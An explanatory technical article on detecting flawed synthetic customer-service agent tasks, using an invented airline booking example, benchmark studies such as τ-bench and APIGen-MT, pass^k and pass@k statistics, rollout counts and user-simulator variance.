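# Using repeated agent rollouts and pass^k to find invalid synthetic tasks

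## What a task blueprint is and how it can be wrong

A customer-service agent is a language model that talks with a customer and uses software tools to act on the customer's account, for example to find an order, rebook a flight or issue a refund. Training one takes many conversations in which an agent did the job properly. Real ones are scarce and expensive to collect and label by hand, so developers simulate them. One language model plays the customer, another plays the agent, and a program checks whether the agent's work produced the right result.

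Every simulated conversation starts from a task blueprint, which specifies what the customer wants and what the agent should do about it. In large synthetic data sets, language models also write the blueprints, and some blueprints are wrong. The recorded solution may charge the wrong amount, or the customer may lack a fact that the agent needs. One way to catch such tasks is to have an agent attempt each one several times and look at the pattern of successes and failures. Developers summarise this pattern with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. Interpreting the failures requires knowing what can be wrong with the task.

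### The simulated service desk

A task belongs to a domain, such as an airline or an online shop. The domain has a database of customers, their orders or reservations, and their payment methods. It also has tools, which are functions the agent can call; some only read the database and others write to it. Finally, it has a policy, a document in ordinary prose that sets out what the agent may do and under which conditions. τ-bench, a public benchmark with a retail and an airline domain, has this structure, and several later data pipelines reuse its domains, tools and scoring.

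The agent starts with the policy and a description of the tools, but not the customer's request. The request is in a hidden instruction given to the user simulator, the language model that plays the customer. The user simulator has no access to the database or the tools. It is typically prompted to reveal the request a little at a time, add no details that are missing from the instruction, and end the conversation with a stop marker once the agent has met the request. The checker, an ordinary program, then scores the attempt 1 or 0. A rollout is one such attempt, from the customer's first message to the final check.

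A correct solution therefore needs facts from different places. The agent has to combine them by asking the customer, looking things up and applying the policy. A task can fail because a fact is missing or in the wrong place.

### Instruction, reference actions and expected outputs

In *APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a data pipeline from Salesforce AI Research, a blueprint has three components. The instruction $q$ describes the customer and the request. The reference actions $a_{gt}$ are the tool calls that the blueprint records as the correct solution (the subscript stands for "ground truth"). The expected outputs $o_{gt}$ are the information that the agent must give the customer. *APIGen-MT* builds the reference actions around write calls and leaves the agent free to look things up in any way.

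In an invented example, an airline's policy lets an economy passenger check one bag free and charges $50 for each additional bag. Customers may pay with any payment method stored in their profile that covers the full price. The booking tool takes two arguments, the number of bags and the number of bags to charge for. It computes the price from the second number and never checks that number against the free allowance.

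The customer, Ana Ruiz, has a credit card and a gift card with a $400 balance in her profile. In version A of the blueprint, the instruction gives her user ID and the flight she wants, which is an economy seat for one from Denver to Seattle on 12 May, without insurance. She has three bags to check, wants to pay by credit card and wants to hear the total. The fare is $180. The reference actions are a single call that books the flight with three bags, charges for two of them and uses the credit card. The expected output is the total, $280.

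τ-bench scores a rollout with the product of two terms, each 0 or 1:

$$r = r_{\text{database}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

For the first term, the checker runs the reference actions on a fresh copy of the database. The term is 1 if the result matches the database that the rollout left behind. The second term is 1 if the agent's messages contain every expected output. There is no partial credit, so in version A, an agent that books correctly but quotes Ana $230 scores 0, and so does an agent that quotes $280 but doesn't book.

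Comparing end states leaves the agent some freedom. It can look up Ana's profile twice, or search for flights before asking about bags, and still arrive at the same database. But the comparison works only if the instruction, the database and the policy together determine one correct final database. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) notes that agent benchmarks rarely check this assumption, and shows several real tasks in which it fails.

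### How a blueprint goes wrong

An invalid blueprint has a defect that makes correct behaviour fail, makes wrong behaviour pass, or leaves more than one correct outcome. A blueprint without such a defect is sound, even if the task is hard. Two more invented versions of Ana's booking are invalid in different ways.

| Version | What differs from A | Reference booking | Score of an agent that follows the policy |
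|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | 3 bags, 2 to charge for, credit card, total $280 | 1 |
| B | The instruction omits the payment method | Same as A | 1 if the customer happens to pick the credit card, 0 if the gift card |
| C | The reference actions and expected output contain a pricing error | 3 bags, 1 to charge for, credit card, total $230 | 0, while an agent that undercharges in the same way scores 1 |

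Version A is the easiest of the three to defend, and people complain about it least. Tasks written for evaluation also have many faults, even though people take far more care over each one than they do with training data. Princeton's *Benchmark* notes on τ-bench list known issues in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including incorrect answer keys, policy contradictions and ambiguous descriptions.

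The simplest defect is an error in the reference actions. They may cancel the wrong order, omit a step the customer asked for, or add one that nobody requested. An agent that does what the customer wants then ends with a different database from the one the reference actions produce, and scores 0.

In version C, the reference action matches the request but breaks the policy. Cao calls this an annotation conflict, meaning that no reading of the policy allows the recorded solution. Task 7 in the airline domain of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, is a real example. According to Cao, its reference actions modify a basic-economy reservation, which the policy forbids, and cancel reservations that meet none of the policy's four conditions for cancelling.

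Errors like these can survive because the tools do not enforce every rule. Cao counted 18 input checks in the τ²-bench airline tools and 32 in the retail tools. In retail, modifying an order changes its status from "pending", and the tools then reject any further write call on that order. Airline reservations keep their status after a change, and according to the policy, the software does not check eligibility for cancellation or compensation. Cao focuses on which rule violations the tools let agents commit, but a faulty reference action goes through the same tools. A retail blueprint that modifies an order twice would therefore produce an error when run, while an airline blueprint that cancels a flight against the rules would run without one.

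Version B has a different fault. Its reference booking is valid, but the instruction doesn't specify how Ana wants to pay, so the user simulator has to make up an answer when the agent asks. If the simulator chooses the gift card, the booking uses most of the card's balance, and the checker rejects a correct booking because the database differs from the reference.

Ambiguity can also come from the policy, in which case it affects every blueprint that relies on the unclear clause. Cao describes a τ²-bench clause under which an agent may offer a certificate for a delayed flight "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". An agent can read the change or cancellation as a precondition, or as the usual setting in which such complaints arise. The reference actions for task 27 follow the second reading and issue a $150 certificate without changing the flights. In one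 rollout, GPT-5 followed the first reading and changed the flights before issuing a $150 certificate. The checker recorded both reference actions as matched, but the rollout scored 0 because the flight change had altered the database.

Rewriting individual tasks does not repair a clause like that. The maintainers of τ³-bench, a later revision, fixed two airline tasks that depend on whether a customer may upgrade a basic-economy ticket and then change the flight. According to Cao, they edited the tasks but left the policy text unchanged, permitting the workaround in one task and refusing it in the other. A generator that writes new blueprints from the same text will run into the same question.

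Sometimes the customer's instruction leaves out information the agent needs to act. Suppose Ana's instruction omitted her user ID, and the policy required the agent to confirm it before booking. A careful agent would ask for the ID, get no usable answer, and stop. Unlike in version B, where any answer leads to some valid booking, no honest conversation could lead to one here. An instruction can also include something a real customer would not know, such as the database's internal code for a credit card. Such a task may be solvable, but it trains the agent to expect customers to provide internal database codes.

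A blueprint is also wrong if it expects the agent to fulfil an impossible request. Princeton's cleaned version of the τ-bench airline set drops tasks whose requested actions are impossible because they refer to past dates. Impossible requests can still make valid tasks, since agents need practice in refusing. *Trajectory2Task* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately generates infeasible requests, such as cancelling an order that has already arrived. The blueprint for that request lists required actions, such as looking up the order's status, and forbidden ones, such as calling the cancellation tool. The agent succeeds if it takes every required action and no forbidden ones.

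Finally, the checker may be at fault. A checker that required the same calls in the same order as the reference would fail an agent that booked Ana's flight with one bag and then added the other two, even if the final reservation were identical. *CoVe* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by accepting any combination of tool calls that produces the required result, with a penalty for actions that serve no part of the request. A checker can also be too lenient. If a blueprint changes nothing in the database and lists no expected outputs, an agent that does nothing scores 1. Wang and colleagues guard against this before they write a task by discarding any recorded solution that neither changes the database, nor hands the customer to a human, nor produces information for the customer.

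### Checks before the first conversation

Developers try to catch these defects before running rollouts, because a rollout is a whole conversation between two language models and takes far more compute than generating a blueprint. APIGen-MT has one of the more thorough sets of checks.

The pipeline first builds a graph of the tools, linking one tool to another when the first tool's output can serve as input to the second and the policy permits the pair. A random walk through the graph picks the tools for a task. Samplers then add customer records, policy rules, a persona and a few example tasks. A language model uses this material to write the instruction, the reference actions and the expected outputs.

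The draft goes through these stages:

1. A format check confirms that every part is present and that each tool call is well formed.
2. An execution check runs the reference actions in the simulated environment, rejects calls with wrong names or argument types, and records the resulting change to the database as a "diff", a list of what differs before and after.
3. Policy tests, which are domain rules rewritten as small Python programs, run against the execution record. They look especially for actions that are legal alone and illegal in combination.
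4. A committee of language models reads the instruction, the actions, the outputs and the diff, and gives a 0 or 1 for correctness, completeness, satisfaction and creativity. A majority vote settles each mark.

A blueprint enters the pool if its average score passes a threshold. If it fails, another prompt summarizes the criticisms as advice, which the generator uses to revise the draft, for up to three rounds in the retail domain and five in the airline domain. With this feedback loop, 70% of task configurations succeed, compared with 28% without it.

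Those two figures measure yield, the share of drafts that are accepted, not the share of accepted blueprints that are sound. The loop revises a draft in response to objections from the same kind of committee that later accepts it. Some of the gain will therefore come from real repairs, but some may come from drafts that have merely lost the features the reviewers objected to. Prabhakar and colleagues also used the same two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, for generation, validation and conversation. A model that misreads a rule when writing a task may well misread it again when reviewing one.

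Versions B and C show the gaps in these checks. Version C passes the format check, and it passes the execution check because the booking tool accepts any number of paid bags. A policy test would stop it only if the test suite includes one for the bag allowance. The committee is a weaker safeguard than it looks because the reviewers' prompt includes the task, the tool descriptions and the diff, but not the policy text. Without the policy, a reviewer has little reason to suspect that the booking should have two paid bags instead of one.

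Version B passes the first three stages because the reference booking names a credit card that exists and that the policy allows. The committee has a fair chance of catching the problem, since its completeness mark covers whether the instruction is detailed enough, and a reviewer who compares the instruction with the diff could notice that nobody told Ana to use the credit card. But acceptance depends on an average, and a quarter of that average is for creativity, which has no bearing on whether the task is sound. Depending on the threshold, a blueprint can lose the completeness mark and still be accepted.

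The larger limitation is that none of these checks runs the conversation. The reviewers see the instruction, solution and database change together, which no participant in a rollout does. The execution check runs a call whose arguments the generator has already filled in, so it cannot show whether an agent could have worked them out by talking to Ana. It follows only the recorded route, so it cannot reveal when another route leads to a different but equally valid database. None of these stages tests the user simulator with an unexpected question. An over-strict checker also appears correct until an agent reaches the right result in a way that the blueprint's writer did not foresee.

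Combining blueprints into longer tasks can introduce new errors. Prabhakar and colleagues join the reference actions of several accepted blueprints for the same persona, and a language model then writes one instruction covering all of them. The policy tests run again, because a return and a cancellation that are each allowed alone may involve the same order, and the committee reviews the result. But the new instruction can still omit a detail that the original instructions included, such as a payment method.

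Other developers have tried to avoid relying on model reviewers. Wang and colleagues object that model judges offer no deterministic guarantee and can miss subtle violations of tool constraints. Their pipeline reverses the order of work. An agent first explores the environment and makes real tool calls, and a language model then writes a request to fit what the agent did. Every task therefore comes with a solution that runs, but that solution can still break a rule that the tools do not enforce, as in version C. The omission in version B can also recur, because a model still writes the instruction.

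Chen and colleagues focus on the instruction. They sample the customer's goals directly from database records, then replace the exact identifiers with the sort of description a person would give. An order number becomes a few of the items in the order, and a payment code becomes "credit card", perhaps with the last four digits. A program checks that each description still matches exactly one record, which would rule out an instruction in which "my card" could mean either of two cards. They claim that solvability follows logically from sampling the goals this way. This is convincing for the records, since the order exists and the customer can identify it, but it doesn't establish that the policy permits what the customer wants done with the order.

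*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026), a ten-domain benchmark in which the simulated customers have moods, shows how many faulty tasks can get past automatic screening. Its pipeline generated 2,266 candidate tasks, replayed the reference actions of each, and used a language model where the replay was inconclusive. It then ran the surviving tasks as conversations, which left 884 for people to review. The final set has 580 tasks. Although every task the reviewers saw had passed the automatic checks and been through a simulated conversation, they had to correct the reference actions in 101 cases, by fixing parameters, adding missing steps or removing needless ones. In 23 cases they replaced internal identifiers, such as payment codes, that a customer would not normally know.

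## Running the rollouts and scoring them

A single rollout reveals little about a task because the two language models in it rarely hold the same conversation twice. If $c$ of $n$ repeated rollouts succeed, $c/n$ is an estimate of the task's pass rate $p$, the probability that one rollout succeeds. Changing the agent or the simulated customer can change the pass rate even if the blueprint stays the same.

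### The procedure

1. Choose one agent and one user simulator, and keep their prompts, tool descriptions and sampling settings unchanged for the whole pool of tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) likewise evaluates a fixed configuration of the agent, the program that runs it and the environment. Log the settings that actually reach each model. When Jain and Sandhu (2026) compared seven user simulators in *UserProxyBench*, Sonnet 4.6 ran without extended thinking because their software didn't forward the parameter.
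2. Load a fresh copy of the database before every rollout. Otherwise the second attempt to cancel an order would find it already cancelled. The tools in τ-bench are deterministic, so the same calls from the same starting point always produce the same database, and any variation comes from the two models' messages.
3. Run the $n$ rollouts independently, so that no attempt has access to an earlier transcript.
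4. Sort the endings before counting failures. A server error or a lost connection is no evidence about the task, and the rollout should run again. Jain and Sandhu had two such errors in 2,625 rollouts and left both out of their scores. Reaching the turn limit is different, since the agent and the customer may be going in circles over a missing fact. It counts as a failure, but with its own label. A task that crashes every time needs a separate look at its tools.
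5. Save the transcript, the score, its database and output terms, and the final database. Failed rollouts can all end in the same wrong database or each in a different one, and the score of 0 hides the difference. In Ana's booking without a payment method, the passes and failures would differ only in the card charged.

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, but setting it to 0 doesn't make rollouts identical. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times at temperature 0 for *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, and they attribute the remaining variation to sources such as floating-point rounding and changing server load. Small differences add up over a long conversation. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found that an agent's benchmark score still had a standard deviation above 1.5 percentage points at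 temperature 0.

Rollouts vary less at temperature 0 than at higher temperatures, though, which makes broken blueprints harder to find, because eight near-copies of one conversation are unlikely to reveal a second valid outcome. The sensible choice is the temperature at which the pipeline will later collect its training conversations, because the measured pass rate then applies to them. Some reasoning models have no temperature setting, and for those Rabanser and colleagues kept the provider's default.

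### From counts to pass^k and pass@k

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* for work such as customer service, where an agent has to be right every time. The older measure, pass@k, comes from code generation, where unit tests can identify a working program among several attempts.

If $p$ were known, pass^k would simply be $p^k$, and pass@k would be $1-(1-p)^k$. In practice only $c$ and $n$ are known. To estimate pass^k, consider every possible choice of $k$ rollouts from the $n$. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ such choices, and $\binom{c}{k}$ of them contain only successes. Since the rollouts are independent, any particular choice is all successes with probability $p^k$. The share of all-success choices therefore equals $p^k$ on average, which makes it an unbiased estimate. The same argument applied to all-failure choices gives pass@k:

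$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Both formulas need $n \ge k$, and $\binom{c}{k}$ is 0 when $c$ is smaller than $k$.

Suppose 6 of 8 rollouts succeed and $k$ is 4. There are 70 ways to choose four rollouts from the eight, and 15 ways to choose four from the six successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or 0.214. Only two rollouts failed, so any four include at least one success, and pass@4 is 1. Raising 6/8 to the fourth power instead gives 0.316. This shortcut overestimates pass^4 on average, because a lucky run of successes raises the fourth power by more than an equally unlucky run lowers it.

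Some benchmarks set $n$ equal to $k$. *Claw-Eval* (2026), for instance, defines pass^k as the fraction of tasks that the agent passes on every trial. This is easy to compute, but each task then contributes only a 0 or a 1.

For a single task, pass^k and pass@k add no information to the pass rate. With $n$ and $k$ fixed, $c$ determines both. These are the values for eight rollouts:

| Successes out of 8 | Pass rate | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass^8 | pass@4 |
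|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 6 | 0.750 | 0.536 | 0.214 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.357 | 0.071 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.214 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.986 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.107 | 0 | 0 | 0.929 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.036 | 0 | 0 | 0.786 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With eight rollouts per task, keeping tasks with a pass^4 of at least 0.2 is the same as keeping tasks with at least six successes. The choice of $k$ only changes how sharply failures lower the score. The first failure lowers the pass rate from 1 to 0.875, pass^4 to 0.5, and pass^8 to 0. A large $k$ also hides differences among the weaker tasks, since pass^4 is 0 whether a task has three successes or none.

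Rabanser and colleagues' measure of outcome consistency, $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$ with $\hat{p} = c/n$, also depends only on the pass rate. It would make a poor filter because it equals 1 whether the agent passes a task every time or fails it every time.

Averaged over many tasks, pass^k reflects how much pass rates vary between tasks, which the average pass rate doesn't show. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks on one attempt and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had a pass rate of 0.61, pass^8 would be only 2%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. The counts for each task show this variation more directly, so a filtering pipeline should store $c$ and $n$ and compute anything else from them.

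### How many rollouts a task needs

A task with no successes may still be solvable. If its pass rate is $p$, then $n$ rollouts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives an upper bound at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Any pass rate above the bound would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. The bound falls slowly as the number of rollouts grows. The table also shows how often a sound task with $p = 0.9$ would pass every rollout.

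| Rollouts | Upper bound on $p$ after no successes | Chance that a task with $p = 0.9$ passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 73% |
| 8 | 0.31 | 43% |
| 16 | 0.17 | 19% |
| 40 | 0.07 | 1.5% |
| 64 | 0.05 | 0.1% |

Prabhakar and colleagues attempted each task up to three times and kept the successful conversations. A task with no successful conversations could still be one that the agent solves more than half the time. To check the retail tasks in τ-bench, Yao and colleagues ran each one more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected every task with a zero or low success rate.

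Chance failures also add up over a large pool. A task with a pass rate of 0.3 fails all eight rollouts with probability 0.058, so about 580 of 10,000 such tasks would have no successes.

More rollouts make a score of zero more informative, but they also make a sound task less likely to pass every time. A rule requiring 8 successes in 8 rollouts would keep only 43% of sound tasks with $p = 0.9$, while requiring 6 of 8 would keep 96%. With a larger $n$, the threshold should be a share of the rollouts rather than all of them.

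Pass rate estimates are least precise when a task's results are mixed. After 6 successes in 8 rollouts, the exact 95% confidence interval for $p$ runs from 0.35 to 0.97. Estimating a pass rate near one half to within ten percentage points takes about 96 rollouts. As *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* points out, part of the spread in any list of estimated pass rates is noise. If every task in a pool had a pass rate of 0.5, estimates from eight rollouts per task would still have a standard deviation of 0.18.

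Published advice often suggests far fewer rollouts, but usually for estimating an average score rather than finding invalid tasks. *VitaBench* (2025), a benchmark of delivery, dining and travel tasks from Meituan's LongCat team, includes a resampling study based on 32 independent trials. For every $k$ from 1 to 20, the team drew sets of $k$ trials and compared their average score with the average of all 32. Using four trials instead of one cut the mean squared error by 77.5%. The team judged the further gain from eight trials marginal and settled on four.

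Averaging alone would produce almost exactly that figure. For independent runs, the mean squared error of an average is proportional to $1/k$, so four runs remove 75% of it. Drawing without replacement from 32 trials raises the expected reduction to 77.4%. By the same arithmetic, eight runs would more than halve the error that remains after four. Four is a reasonable compromise between cost and precision, but the study doesn't identify a point where more runs stop helping.

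It also concerns the average over a whole benchmark, where errors on different tasks partly cancel out. This cancellation doesn't help us decide whether to discard a particular task. After no successes in four rollouts, the upper bound on that task's pass rate is still 0.53.

The same applies to calculations for comparing two agents. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis based on 500 programming tasks, in which detecting a gain of two percentage points took about 9 runs of the full set and detecting a gain of one point took about 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. If an agent failed a task in all 36 runs, the upper bound on its success rate for that task would still be 0.08.

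### Stopping early

Most tasks don't need all their rollouts. If the rule is to keep tasks with at least 6 successes in 8, you can stop after the third failure or the sixth success without changing the decision. A task that always fails then needs three rollouts instead of eight.

Stopping early saves more rollouts when the aim is only to find tasks with no successful rollouts, because each task can stop at its first success. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 tasks, 800 have a pass rate of 0.7 and 200 can't be solved. Running every task 40 times would take 40,000 rollouts. Stopping each task at its first success reduces the expected total to about 9,100, which is 77% fewer. The unsolvable tasks account for 8,000 of the remaining rollouts.

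However, stopping at a success inflates the estimated pass rate. A task with $p = 0.5$ stops after one rollout half the time, with an apparent pass rate of 1, and its estimates average 0.69. The formulas for pass^k and pass@k also fail, because they assume that $n$ was fixed in advance. The upper bound for tasks with no successes remains valid, because those tasks run all their planned rollouts.

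A two-stage design avoids most of the distortion. Every task gets eight rollouts, and only tasks with no successes get another 32. In the invented pool this takes about 14,400 rollouts, which still saves 64%, and it gives a usable pass rate for every task that an agent can solve reasonably often. The rollouts within each stage can also run in parallel, whereas deciding whether to stop after each result would mean running them one by one.

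The simulated customer alone can be expensive. In Jain and Sandhu's experiments, its cost ranged from $0.006 per conversation with GPT-4.1 mini to $0.18 with Sonnet 4.6. At the Sonnet price, simulating the customer in 40,000 rollouts would cost about $7,400, or about $2,700 with the two-stage design.

### The user simulator as a source of variance

Part of the variation between rollouts comes from the simulated customer, which may omit a request, make up a detail or end the conversation too soon. The checker then records a failure even if the agent did nothing wrong. If this happens in 2% of conversations, an otherwise perfect agent passes all eight rollouts only 85% of the time. At 10%, the figure falls to 43%.

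Prabhakar and colleagues tried to stabilise the customer in 2025. At each turn their simulator drafted four replies, and a self-critique step picked the one that best fitted the instruction. They ran the τ-bench retail tasks five times with each version of the customer:

| Agent | Customer | Average success rate | Variance across five trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Plain | 62.8% | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o | Best of four | 67.0% | 2.6 |
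| xLAM-2-70b | Plain | 67.1% | 9.7 |
| xLAM-2-70b | Best of four | 68.8% | 4.0 |

For GPT-4o, the standard deviation fell from 3.3 percentage points to 1.6. The improvement is plausible, and both agents show it, but five trials are very few for estimating a variance. The GPT-4o variances differ by a factor of 4.3, and a standard F-test would require about 6.4 for significance at the 5% level. The higher average suggests that the plain customer had been causing some of the failures.

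More recent results cast doubt on self-critique as a general remedy. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of simulator for *ARGUS*, using six language models as the customer. Another model judged how faithfully each simulator followed its instructions. In retail, adding a verification step changed the score by between −1.8 and +3.7 points, and adding a reflection step lowered it for all six models. Both steps rely on a model checking its own work, as does choosing the best of four drafts, though the methods differ. A simulator can also become more consistent without becoming more faithful if it makes the same mistake every time.

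Zheng and colleagues had more success with an explicit list of what the customer still had to do. Before each reply, their simulator updates the list using a few fixed operations, such as adding or removing an item. With the largest of the six models, the fidelity score in retail rose from 73.1 to 91.3, and the agent's success rate rose from 50.4% to 64.4%. In the airline domain, fidelity also improved, but the agent's success rate fell from 47.2% to 42.4%. A more faithful customer can evidently make a task harder, perhaps because it no longer reveals information it shouldn't.

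Estimates of how often simulators go wrong depend heavily on what counts as an error. Zheng and colleagues found that the plain retail simulator broke one of its behavioural constraints in 44.8% of conversations, left part of its goal unfinished in 18.5% and ended too soon in 8.4%. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), two annotators counted only simulated customer errors that could prevent even a correct agent from succeeding, and found them in 4 of 194 conversations. In *VitaBench*, the simulated customer was responsible for 9.2% of 76 failed scoring criteria. This share is higher partly because the sample contained only failures.

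The gap between 2% and 45% makes sense if most errors have little effect on the score, and Jain and Sandhu's results support that explanation. The most common fault in their experiments was giving information before the agent asked for it, which changed the agent's pass rate by only about four percentage points on average. Abandoning or changing the goal was much rarer but lowered the pass rate by 51.5 points, so it matters most for a filter that looks for unsolved tasks. Early disclosure does more harm to the training data, since it led the agent to make about one fewer tool call in successful conversations.

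Changing the model that plays the customer can also shift the pass rate. Jain and Sandhu kept GPT-5.5 as the agent, and its average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 across the seven simulators. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found a smaller range with GPT-4o as the agent, from 67.0% with Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark of tool use with a simulated user, changing the user's model had little effect, with standard deviations of 2.2 and 1.4 on the two main scores.

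Seshadri and colleagues also replaced the simulator with people. On tasks that GPT-4o had failed in all five runs with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with participants in the United States. Some of this difference would appear even if people and simulators behaved identically, because the upper bound on the success rate after no successes in five runs is 0.45, and agents tend to do better the next time on tasks selected for a bad result. Selection is less likely to explain the result on easier tasks, where the success rate fell from 60% with the simulator to 39.0% with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that simulated customers are too cooperative, provide too much information at the start and raise agents' success rates above those with real people.

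Scoring every simulated customer automatically can help to find conversations worth reading, but discarding the low-scoring ones before counting doesn't guarantee that the rest are sound. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) deliberately introduced faults into a simulator and checked whether existing quality measures detected them. All three sets of measures failed to detect a simulator that gave one agent more favourable feedback than others, even though this changed the agents' scores and ranks.

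Random simulator errors matter less as the number of rollouts grows. If the simulated customer derails one conversation in ten at random, eight derailments in a row are practically impossible, so when all eight rollouts fail, the failures must have some other cause. But a simulator that systematically misreads an instruction will probably do so in every rollout, and running 64 instead of 8 only makes the wrong result look more certain. A few rollouts with a different model as the customer are a better use of the budget. Their counts should stay separate from the first set, because the task's pass rate depends on which model plays the customer.

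## What zero, mixed and full success reveal

Valid and invalid tasks can produce the same number of successes. If all eight rollouts fail, the blueprint may record the wrong solution, or the task may be too hard for the agent. The table lists the pattern each defect usually produces and the valid tasks that also produce it.

| Cause | What happens in the rollouts | Usual pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference actions | Correct work leaves a different database from the reference | Zero success |
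| A missing fact that nothing can replace, such as a user ID | The agent asks, gets no usable answer and stops | Zero success |
| An impossible request recorded as fulfilled | The agent rightly refuses, but the checker expects a change | Zero success |
| An over-strict checker | Only some of the correct routes score 1 | Zero or mixed |
| Several valid outcomes | The customer or the agent picks one, and only one scores 1 | Mixed success |
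| Simulator drift | The customer departs from the instruction in some conversations | Mixed success |
| An over-lenient checker | Incomplete or wrong work scores 1 | Full success |
| None: the task is sound but hard | The agent makes its own mistakes | Zero or mixed |
| None: the task is sound and easy | The agent does the job | Full success |

### When every rollout fails

Most defects that cause zero success affect every rollout. If the reference actions cancel the wrong order, or Ana's instruction lacks her user ID, a careful agent fails in every conversation. The pass rate is then 0, or close to 0 if the agent occasionally makes the mistake that is in the blueprint.

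An over-strict checker produces less predictable results. If it rejected bags added after the booking, an agent that always includes bags in the booking would pass, one that always adds them later would fail, and one that switches between the two would get mixed results.

Developers treat zero success in opposite ways. In *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (2026), an agent failed all three attempts at 38% of the command-line tasks, which the developers class as potentially challenging problems for future work. For the same kind of work, Reflection AI discarded every task that a strong model failed to solve within $k$ attempts, although it acknowledged that repeated failure doesn't prove a task impossible or badly specified (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Three failures are too few to show whether a task is hard or invalid.

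Tasks can also look harder than they are because of faults outside the blueprint. Reflection AI lists missing context, formatting errors in the model's input, websites that the agent can't reach, and overly strict memory or time limits. When every rollout in a group failed on a software task, the company used model judges to investigate whether the cause was genuine difficulty, underspecified requirements, a broken environment or a grading failure.

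A task can be invalid even if its reference solution passes the checker, because that solution can satisfy requirements that the agent never sees. In *ProbeAgent* (2026), a study of how to diagnose agents' failures, the reference solutions passed in all nine audited environments where every tested agent had failed, so a score of 1 was possible in each. But reviewers in the same study found that the checker imposed an unstated requirement in 255 of 1,451 rounds of building test environments.

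With a weak agent, zero success is often uninformative. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports experiments with small coding agents in which the unmodified agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight runs. Two modified agents together made eight more attempts at each of these 83 tasks and solved seven of them at least once. The study attributes these successes to the extra attempts, not to the modifications. This is plausible, because an agent with a pass rate of 0.1 on a task has a 43% chance of failing it eight times in a row. Deleting every task with zero success in the unmodified agent's runs would have removed almost two thirds of the set.

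### When some rollouts succeed

Version B of Ana's booking, which omits the payment method, leaves success partly to chance. Suppose the agent handles such a booking correctly 90% of the time, and the simulated customer names the credit card, as the checker expects, half the time. A rollout succeeds only if both happen:

$$p = 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$$

The probability that all eight rollouts fail is $0.55^8$, or 0.8%. A filter that flags only tasks with zero successes would therefore miss this defect more than 99% of the time. The most likely results are three, four or five successes, which together have a probability of 69%.

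These counts don't show that the payment method is missing. A sound booking task with a tricky fare rule might also have a pass rate of 0.45, and its number of successes in eight rollouts would then follow the same binomial distribution as version B's. More rollouts would estimate the pass rate more precisely, but someone would still have to look at the saved databases or transcripts to find its cause.

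The 50% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. A language model playing Ana may strongly prefer one card, perhaps because people usually pay for flights that way. With the agent's skill still at 0.9, the same defect can produce any of the patterns:

| Customers who name the credit card | Pass rate | No successes in 8 | 1 to 7 successes | 8 successes in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
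| 10% | 0.09 | 47% | 53% | 0% |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.8% | 99% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0% | 81% | 19% |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0% | 57% | 43% |

If the simulator always chooses the credit card, version B gets the same results as a sound task with a pass rate of 0.9. Switching simulators could expose the defect, or hide one that the first simulator had exposed.

Yao and colleagues warn of the same omission. For each τ-bench task, they ran a trial with the draft instruction, read the transcript and revised the wording, repeating this until they were certain no ambiguity remained. This works for a benchmark of 165 tasks, but people can't check each blueprint this closely when a pipeline generates thousands.

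Simulator drift also produces mixed results, and how often it happens depends partly on the agent. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users long instructions with options to try in order, such as a list of car models for a taxi. They scripted the tools' responses so that almost every deviation came from the simulator. One simulator completed 62.8% of 500 workflows as instructed when the assistant's replies said only which task had succeeded or failed. The same simulator completed 92.8% when the assistant repeated the details of each attempt. The researchers attribute the improvement to the fuller replies serving as an external memory.

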